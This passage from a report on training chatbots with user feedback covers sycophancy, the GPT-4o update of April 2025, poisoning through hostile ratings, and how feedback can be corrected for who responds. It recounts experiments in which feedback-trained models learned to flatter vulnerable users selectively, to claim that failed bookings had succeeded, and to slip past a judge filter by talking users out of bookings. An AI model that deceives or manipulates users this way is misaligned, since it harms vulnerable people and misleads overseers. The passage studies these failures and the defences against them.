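| Crowdworkers playing the part of users | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Annotators in five countries, in a project on diverse values | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

The people most like a product's ordinary users rewarded agreement with false moral claims the most. The comparison is imperfect because the answers in Chatbot Arena usually came from two different models, which would have differed in other ways too. But it suggests that the second premise is better supported for user feedback than for ratings from carefully instructed annotators.

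### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI trains ChatGPT on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. In spring 2025 the company prepared an update to GPT-4o that combined several changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

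Some invented numbers show how easily this can happen. Say a flattering answer scores 0.5 lower than an honest one on the primary signal and 1 higher on the thumbs signal. If the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, the honest answer comes out ahead:

0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.2

If the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer scores 0.1 higher. It scores higher whenever the thumbs signal gets more than a third of the weight, so a modest change in the weights can reverse which answer training rewards.

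OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but its release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy. The company launched the model based on its figures despite the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

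The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone on Friday. The model complimented users, and by OpenAI's account it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* relays a Bloomberg report about a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, which ChatGPT supplied. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it made the prompt edit and rollback described earlier.

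The company then promised several reforms:

- It would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the A/B test looked good.
- It would give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release.
- It would add tests for sycophancy and improve its other offline and live tests.
- It would announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

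The episode fits the argument well but doesn't prove it. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The fuller account of May 2 calls its diagnosis an early assessment and says that each of the combined changes may have contributed. Memory is one possible cause, since OpenAI had seen it make sycophancy worse in some cases. Later evidence supports this possibility. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a matching profile of the user just before her question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. To measure the effect of the thumbs signal, OpenAI would have to train the same update without it and compare the two, but neither account mentions such a comparison.

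Similar evidence could matter in court. Yang and colleagues mention lawsuits against OpenAI that followed cases of reinforced delusions, a teenager's suicide and a murder-suicide. The claims that a chatbot contributed to these harms are allegations. A court could accept them without showing that training on users' approval caused the chatbot's behavior, because sycophancy has other sources.

### An experiment with vulnerable users

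OpenAI's update flattered people indiscriminately, which is partly why so many noticed. An earlier experiment suggests that a model can learn to be choosier. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started with a version of Llama 3 that had 8 billion weights and had already gone through safety training. They trained it in four settings:

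- In therapy conversations, a user wanted encouragement for a harmful habit, such as gambling or heavy drinking.
- In booking conversations, a user asked for a flight, table or ticket. The booking tool always failed, and the user couldn't see that it had.
- In advice conversations, a user was wondering whether to try something risky, such as smoking. Users who went ahead had a good time and gave higher ratings afterwards.
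- In political conversations, a user revealed an opinion while asking a question.

Another language model played the users and rated each answer from 1 to 10. The researchers counted the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-ups and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-downs. They trained the chatbot on both with KTO, collected new conversations with the updated version, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

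Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The therapy chatbot praised a pharmacist's plan to sell medicine from her workplace to pay for lottery tickets. The booking chatbot told users that failed bookings had succeeded. The advice chatbot left out the risks, and more users went ahead. The political chatbot, which had been agreeable from the start, began to endorse even extreme views.

In these first runs every user rewarded bad behaviour, which is especially unrealistic for therapy. The researchers therefore made most of the therapy users prefer sound advice and left a minority who rewarded encouragement of their harmful habits. Even when that minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to give them that encouragement while treating everyone else properly.

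Simple arithmetic explains why. Let harmful flattery gain 1 point of approval with the vulnerable 2% and lose 1 point with the other 98%, compared with honest help:

- flattering everyone: 0.02 × 1 − 0.98 × 1 = −0.96
- flattering only the 2%: 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0 = +0.02

Training leads the model to flatter only the users who reward flattery, because this earns slightly higher ratings than being honest with everyone. A developer who checked only whether the model flatters all users would miss this and conclude that ratings protect users from flattery.

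The calculation assumes that the model can tell the two groups apart. Even if it recognises every vulnerable user, it loses the whole gain once it also flatters about 2% of the others. Telling the groups apart was easy in the main experiment, because notes on each user described the vulnerable ones as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. But the model also learned to use an irrelevant cue in a variant where the notes differed only in saying that vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue.

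Without such a cue, the model was worse at targeting vulnerable users. When both groups opened with identical messages, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with other users. By the same scoring, this behavior still gains approval overall if half of users are vulnerable (0.5 × 0.75 − 0.5 × 0.20 = +0.28), but it loses approval if only 2% are (0.02 × 0.75 − 0.98 × 0.20 = −0.18). Targeting a small minority therefore depends on good information about each user, which a chatbot's memory provides.

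The way the researchers chose examples probably contributed as well. They counted only the top 6.25% of conversations as thumbs-ups, so users who took part in 2% of conversations could have supplied up to 32% of the positive examples.

### Why the safeguards and standard tests fell short

Williams and colleagues tried two ways of keeping the benefits of user feedback without the harm. In the first, they mixed existing safety data into every round of training. This hardly reduced harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the total. It did improve the model's scores on standard tests, so a developer could easily have believed the problem was shrinking.

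In the second, a judge model (GPT-4o-mini) removed harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions tested worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, it stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead. For example, it asked whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Cursor's coding agent similarly put off risky edits by asking questions. The judge let many of the booking conversations through, even though it could see the failed tool call and its instructions listed hiding an error as an example of deception.

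In the therapy and political settings, the judge removed most of the seriously harmful examples, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that the judge had accepted. A filter that classifies nearly every conversation correctly may therefore not be enough, because training can amplify a slight tendency in the remaining examples.

The standard tests missed the problem because they didn't cover situations like a gullible gambler asking for permission to place another bet. Two of them measured sycophancy, by hinting at the answer to a quiz question or by asking for comments on a poem the user claimed to like. A third measured whether the model completed sentences in a toxic way. Scores often barely changed after training, and for the therapy model with 2% vulnerable users they didn't change at all.

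A judge model could spot the overt cases when it read the chatbot's answers to conversations like those in training. Only the developer has those conversations, so an outside auditor couldn't run the same check. Reading the model's reasoning was of limited help, because when the researchers gave the therapy model space to think before answering, it nearly always justified its harmful advice as being good for the user.

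### Objections to the experiment

An obvious objection is that Williams and colleagues wrote the weakness into their simulated users. They reply that some real people surely reward validation, judge too early or fail to see what a chatbot has done, and that the 2% result requires only a few such people. Running the experiment on vulnerable people would be expensive and hard to defend ethically. They also point to a study by Wen and colleagues from the same year, in which models trained on feedback learned to mislead real people about whether the models' answers were correct.

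This is a fair defence of what the experiment was meant to show. The experiment tests the third premise, that a model will find and use the gap between approval and benefit, but it assumes the second. The ratings of Claude's conversations partly support the second premise, because real users approved of worrying conversations. Neither study shows how large the vulnerable minority is in any actual product.

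The settings are also unrealistic, since real booking tools don't always fail and risky habits don't reliably turn out well. The researchers concede this and say they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not how often it would. If a tool failed once in a hundred times, user feedback would still reward lying about the failure. But the model would have far fewer examples to learn from, and a user who arrived at the airport without a ticket might complain.

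The model's age and size are another limitation. The researchers found the same pattern in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion weights, but those are also small by the standards of late 2026. They expect better optimisation to make manipulation more effective, and a stronger model could recognise vulnerable users more easily. But its developer may also train it on better rewards. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model the size of Claude Sonnet 4.5, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies. Choosing from more answers did not change the rate of such replies much.

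So a reward model with broader aims seems to remove most of the push towards harm without creating a push away from it. However, picking from 32 answers is mild compared with a full training run, and in the charming-answer example the direction of the effect changed between 4 answers and 32.

### Asking people again later

If people approve of bad advice because they don't yet know how it will turn out, a developer could wait and ask them afterwards. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea with chatbots that advise shoppers. When the researchers trained a chatbot on ratings given at the end of the conversation, its ratings rose while the real benefit to customers fell below zero. It told customers who needed an 8K television that certain models had that resolution when none did.

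In their alternative, a rater judges the advice only after the conversation ends, the simulated customer decides whether to buy, and a language model simulates what happens next. The simulation can work without being perfect because the outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot promised, so the chatbot can't improve its score by raising false hopes.

They then had 200 people shop with one chatbot or the other:

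| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating at the end of the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

An ordinary A/B test would measure only the first row, which shows practically no difference between a chatbot that left most customers with regrets and one that didn't.

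The outcome of a shopping recommendation is relatively easy to simulate, because a table of product features can show whether the customer got what she needed. The result of advice about leaving a husband would be much harder to simulate. In the study with real people, only buyers learned anything new before they rated again, so a chatbot that had talked someone out of a good purchase would have kept its rating. This matters because the booking chatbot learned to talk people out of things. Later ratings also don't help when the user never finds out that the answer was harmful. Most of the Claude users who had acted on a distorted belief went on believing it.

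After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said that it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Measuring this should catch advice that users come to regret. But participants in the quarrel experiments were more willing to go back to the sycophantic chatbot, and many ChatGPT users later demanded the return of GPT-4o. A measure based on whether people come back could therefore reward the sycophancy it is supposed to prevent.

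### Other rewards and weaker optimisation

A developer can balance approval against other signals, as Meta did when it trained on Love reactions alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. This works only if the other signals carry enough weight and don't share the bias, which an AI judge may do. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote grading instructions for an AI judge that emphasized values like empathy, supportiveness and social harmony. A small model trained on those grades for 1,000 steps agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than one trained on grades from instructions that played those values down. The researchers had deliberately picked values likely to cause trouble, and randomly chosen ones had effects in both directions, but few developers would see a request for empathy as a risk.

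The developer can also limit the optimisation by stopping early or penalising the model more for drifting from its starting point. In the charming-answer example, stopping at four answers would have been best, but she would need an independent measure of honesty to know that. A tight limit also holds back the improvements she wants.

Shapira and colleagues propose a more precise correction, which subtracts just enough from the reward for agreeing that training can't make sycophancy more common. To apply it, the developer has to recognise when a user's claim is false, and she may not know. The correction also doesn't remove any sycophancy the model already had. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, OLMo 3's score for abandoning correct answers under pressure rose from 60.5% before preference training to 63.8% after it, so even a perfect correction would only have kept it at 60.5%.

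Telling a model not to be sycophantic takes less work, but Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) report in *SWAY* that it helps only moderately and can backfire. They brought sycophancy close to zero in six models by having each model first consider what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite. The models still responded to real evidence, which matters because a model that never gives way is no use to a user who is right. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) argues that remedies should preserve a model's ability to change its mind.

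### Tests that can stop a launch

A company can also measure sycophancy directly and refuse to release a model that shows too much of it. Measurement seems to have helped at OpenAI. Sycophancy fell both in live use and on the targeted test that the company reported when it launched GPT-5. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence*, a page on a site that collects test results, reports that sycophancy fell in early live tests by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

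Other models may not have followed. Губайловский's article for the Russian site TechInsider, *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, describes a Stanford study of how language models' known weaknesses have changed over the years. Nearly half had disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, but three had got worse, including the tendency to agree with users.

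A test can block a launch only for a problem that someone thought to measure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable across settings. The company also has to decide how high a failure rate it will accept, and an average can be a poor basis for that decision. Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, according to figures quoted by Willison (2026), but the rate was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality. A rule that allowed 10% overall would approve this model. To catch a model like the one in the therapy experiment, a company would have to break the results down further, by the kind of person asking, and include people who want bad advice among its test users.

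## Unrepresentative and hostile feedback

A developer needs feedback from every kind of person to break results down by the kind of person asking, but she seldom gets it. Suppose 60 users give low ratings to a shopping bot's answers about a new phone in one week. They may be people who rate everything, customers who sincerely want a different sort of answer from most, or employees of a rival phone maker. She should give the habitual raters less weight, offer the customers a choice of answers, and ignore the rival's employees, but the log could look the same in all three cases.

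### Who rates chatbots

Users rarely give ratings. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of Cider Chat, an assistant for programmers, for nine weeks. They rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%.

There is less evidence about who gives feedback. In Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey, daily users of ChatGPT were more likely to press the thumbs buttons, and people who had used AI tools before were more likely to write comments, but both links were weak. The survey dates from May 2023, and over three quarters of the respondents were aged 18 to 34, so it is a poor guide to ChatGPT's users today. Of the 78 respondents who hadn't used the feedback features, about a third didn't know they existed.

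Sharma and colleagues suspect that Claude's users mostly rate conversations that went notably well or badly. The user base also changes. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) found in *How People Use ChatGPT* that, among users whose first names suggest a gender, about 80% had typically masculine names in the first few months after ChatGPT's release, but 48% did in June 2025. Ratings from those early months would therefore be unrepresentative of current users, even if they were representative at the time.

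### Correcting for who responds

Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users, and 10% of them give 60% of the ratings. The developer asks whether people prefer short answers or long ones:

| | Users | Ratings | Share preferring short answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent raters | 100 | 600 | 80% |
| Everyone else | 900 | 400 | 30% |

If she counts every rating equally, short answers win:

(600 × 0.8 + 400 × 0.3) / 1,000 = 60%

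If she weights each group by its share of users, they lose:

0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 35%

This is the same idea as the weights for reusing old reactions. Each rating from a frequent rater counts for a sixth of a rating, and each rating from anyone else counts for 2.25. The uneven weights reduce precision, so 1,000 ratings are about as informative as 490 with equal weights.

The developer also has to decide whether to give equal weight to each user or to each message. She can't use statistics to make this choice. If the frequent raters send 40% of all messages and she weights messages equally, the result is 50%.

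Weighting also assumes that the people in a group who rate have similar preferences to those who don't. Suppose 300 of the other 900 users never rate anything because they find the chatbot's language hard to read, and 90% of them prefer short answers. The true share of all users who prefer short answers is then 53%. The raw figure of 60% was closer to this than the weighted 35%, because the weighting treated these 300 users as if they had the same preferences as the raters in their group, who mostly like long answers.

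Even if the developer knew about a group that submits no ratings, she couldn't correct for its absence by weighting the ratings she has. People who have left are also missing from the user count, so if 200 people quit last month because the answers were too long, weighting would only make the ratings more representative of the users who stayed. She would have to contact former users and a random sample of current users who don't submit ratings, and perhaps pay them to reply.

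Users' opinions of an answer also affect whether they rate it. Suppose 1,000 answers get 10 thumbs-ups and 30 thumbs-downs. Those counts could mean that 25% of the answers were satisfactory, if satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to rate, or that 75% were, if dissatisfied users are nine times as likely to rate.

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, measured the effect of unrepresentative feedback by simulating ratings for answers that GPT-4 had already scored. The plain average of the ratings was 25 to 43 percentage points off. Their statistical corrections, which grouped the conversations by topic, were still 22 to 33 points off. When the researchers added rough knowledge of how often people respond, the error fell to between 4 and 13 points.

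They say a developer can get this knowledge from the feedback channel by seeing how often users give a thumbs-up and how far thumbs-downs outnumber thumbs-ups. But in the example with 40 ratings, those counts are the same whether the quality is 25% or 75%. The developer would need outside evidence, such as ratings from randomly chosen users.

### When sincere users disagree

Even if every user gave feedback, their preferences would differ. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, recruited 23,404 people in the US and UK to compare 28 models, two at a time, and weighted the results to match census data. A model's rank in one age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and tenth among Britons aged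 55 and over.

The choice of whom to count matters in practice. Chatterji and colleagues found that adults under 26 sent nearly half of adult users' messages to ChatGPT. A developer who weighted every message equally would mostly follow young people's tastes, while weighting by census data would give older people more influence than their share of messages would.

Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, gives the example of 60% of annotators preferring direct answers and 40% preferring careful caveats. Training can turn this modest majority into near-total dominance. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 60% preference corresponds to a score gap of log(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. Suppose the starting model gives each kind of answer half the time, and training penalises drift from that model with weight *w*. The best policy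 under this reward then has

odds of a direct answer = e^(gap / w) = 1.5^(1/w)

The model gives direct answers 60% of the time when *w* is 1 and 98% of the time when *w* is 0.1, so at the lower setting the 40% of users who want caveats hardly ever get them.

Averaging can also produce a compromise that suits nobody. If 60% of users want 50-word answers and 40% want 300-word answers, a model that aims for the average writes 150 words. Gârbacea calls this kind of result "preference mediocrity". When users split evenly between two answers, a reward model gives both the same score, just as it would if nobody cared which one they got.

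Small disagreements add up, too. If users split 60 to 40 on each of three unrelated matters, such as length, formality and technical detail, only 22% are in the majority on all three.

### One shared model or personal settings

A developer who wants to keep a single model can try to protect the group it serves worst. One method trains a separate reward model for each group and then optimises for whichever group has the lowest reward. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, find that this method performs poorly when that group is a minority. Their method also learns from what the groups have in common, which raised its win rate against the older method by up to 20%.

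This works best when most people can accept the same answer, such as one that starts with a direct reply and puts the caveats below it. A single answer can't satisfy both users who want 50 words and users who want 300.

Gârbacea argues for personalised models instead, because users with minority tastes gain and the majority loses nothing. She cites gains of 15% to 30% on LaMP, a benchmark for such models. Her argument seems right for length and tone, where one person's choice doesn't affect anyone else. But a new user has no history for the system to learn from, so the developer still has to choose a default for everyone.

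Personal settings are a bad way to resolve disagreements about facts. If 40% of users believe a false claim about a vaccine, the developer should neither average their view with everyone else's nor give them their own version of the answer. Gârbacea acknowledges the dangers of filter bubbles and manipulation, and proposes keeping personalisation within safety limits that apply to everyone.

Those limits will be hard to agree on. For example, she wants financial advice to respect each person's tolerance for risk, but a chatbot trained on approval may learn to exploit a gambler's high tolerance.

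### Users who try to steer the system

In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot meant to learn from talking to people on Twitter. Users got it to post racist and abusive messages, and Microsoft took it offline within a day, blaming a coordinated attack. In some of the worst posts, Tay was only repeating what users had told it to say, so the episode is weaker evidence about learning from feedback than people often suppose.

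Someone who wants to change a current chatbot for other users can usually only write prompts and rate the answers. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether that is enough for poisoning, the deliberate corruption of training data. They trained Zephyr, a small open model, on 2,000 rated answers. Of these, 10% had hostile ratings that rewarded a chosen falsehood or an insecure way of writing code.

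In multiple-choice questions about an invented animal, the model picked the false claim 5% of the time before training and up to 65% afterwards. With false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 81%. A hundred hostile ratings mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones still raised the rate to 73%. A large volume of honest feedback may therefore dilute an attack less than developers hope.

The effect was much weaker when the model had to write its own answers. At these volumes it didn't repeat the invented facts or the false news, and even when half of 10,000 ratings were hostile, it gave the false content in only 16% of answers. When the researchers put just 200 false examples straight into the training data, the figure was 93%. Restricting users to rating the model's own answers therefore seems to give real protection against invented facts, but it gave little for code, where the model used the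 insecure pattern in 60% of its solutions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it's easier to make a model favour something it already knows how to do than to teach it a new fact.

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis by Nika and colleagues, which found that an attacker may need a large set of poisoned data to mislead a model trained on stored preferences. Commercial systems may also have safeguards that the open models in these experiments lack.

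Hostile ratings can distort tests as well as training. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* uses an offline simulation of Chatbot Arena to estimate that about a thousand hostile votes could change the ranking if the site had no defences. The researchers worked with the site's developers to add defences.

### Defences, and whom they silence

The simplest defence is to limit each user's influence. If only one rating per person counts, a hundred hostile ratings require a hundred accounts. The same limit reduces response bias. In the example with the frequent raters, if the other 400 ratings came from 400 different people, counting each person once would put support for short answers at 40%, close to the weighted 35%.

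Attackers can create fake accounts, but this costs money and leaves traces. *IndirectAD* (2025), a study of attacks on recommender systems, suggests checking whether groups of new accounts behave unusually alike. Such anomaly detection is limited because attackers can imitate ordinary behaviour. *Efficient and Robust Online Learning to Rank in Decentralized Systems* (2026) describes attacks that stay within the normal spread of honest contributions, so outlier filters miss them.

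The developer can also hold back an update until she has compared the new version's answers with the old one's. General tests aren't enough, since the poisoned models' scores on a test of general knowledge hardly changed. She should look at the topics where feedback was concentrated and check any new claims against sources that users can't influence. She can also run a security scanner on code that the new version writes.

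Filters can also remove valid complaints. Suppose a chatbot starts putting its answers in a new kind of table, and 10,000 people rate it. Of these, 9,950 can see the table, and 95% of them like it. The other 50 are blind, and all mark it down because their screen readers can't read it. Their ratings come from a small group, concern one feature, arrive in the same week and disagree with nearly everyone else's. A coordinated attack would look much the same. Discarding these ratings would raise approval from 94.5% to 95% and remove the only evidence of the fault.

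A filter that compares each rating with a model's prediction can also flag sincere ratings from a minority as errors. Gârbacea cites research showing that models can predict the majority's preferences well while getting those of minority annotators wrong.

It is therefore safer to keep unusual feedback out of automatic training and send it to a person who can check whether the complaint is true. In this case, she could open the table with a screen reader. The number of people who complained would help her decide how urgently to fix the fault, but not whether it exists.

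### Consent to training on conversations

Training on feedback usually means training on the surrounding conversation, and the major providers let consumers refuse. OpenAI may train on ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* allows training on Gemini chats while the Keep Activity setting is on.

Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) told Claude's users that, to keep using the product, they would have to choose whether to allow training on their data. The company keeps the data for five years if they allow it and for 30 days if they don't. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) describes this as a move from opt-in to opt-out, because the new terms permit training unless the user disables the setting. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* states that users still had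 this control under the version that took effect in July 2026.

A rating can override a refusal, as mentioned earlier for OpenAI, and Anthropic and Google have similar exceptions:

| Provider | How a consumer can refuse | What a rating may still provide |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opt out in the privacy portal, or use Temporary Chat | The whole conversation |
| Anthropic | Turn off the training setting, or use an incognito chat | The whole conversation |
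| Google | Turn off Keep Activity, or use a temporary chat | The last 24 hours of chats, including uploaded files |

If a user refuses to let Anthropic train on her chats, it stops using her stored chats in future training runs, but her data stays in models it has already trained. Once human reviewers have read a chat, Google keeps it for up to three years, even if the user deletes her activity. Businesses get more protection by default. OpenAI doesn't train on their data unless they opt in, and Anthropic doesn't unless they allow it or send feedback.

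Leaving out users who refused to let their conversations be used for training can skew what a developer learns. Suppose 200 of 1,000 conversations are about health, and the users in half of those and a fifth of the others have refused. The developer is left with 100 health conversations out of 740, so health appears to make up 13.5% of use instead of 20%. Chatterji and colleagues excluded users who had refused training, along with deleted conversations and users who gave their age as under 18, so their figures on what people use ChatGPT for could be off in this way.

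The exception for ratings makes the sample even less representative. People who have refused to let their conversations be used for training enter the data only when they rate an answer, which may be when it was unusually good or bad. A developer could pay some of these users to share a week of conversations to learn what they normally ask, but the most private people would probably still refuse.
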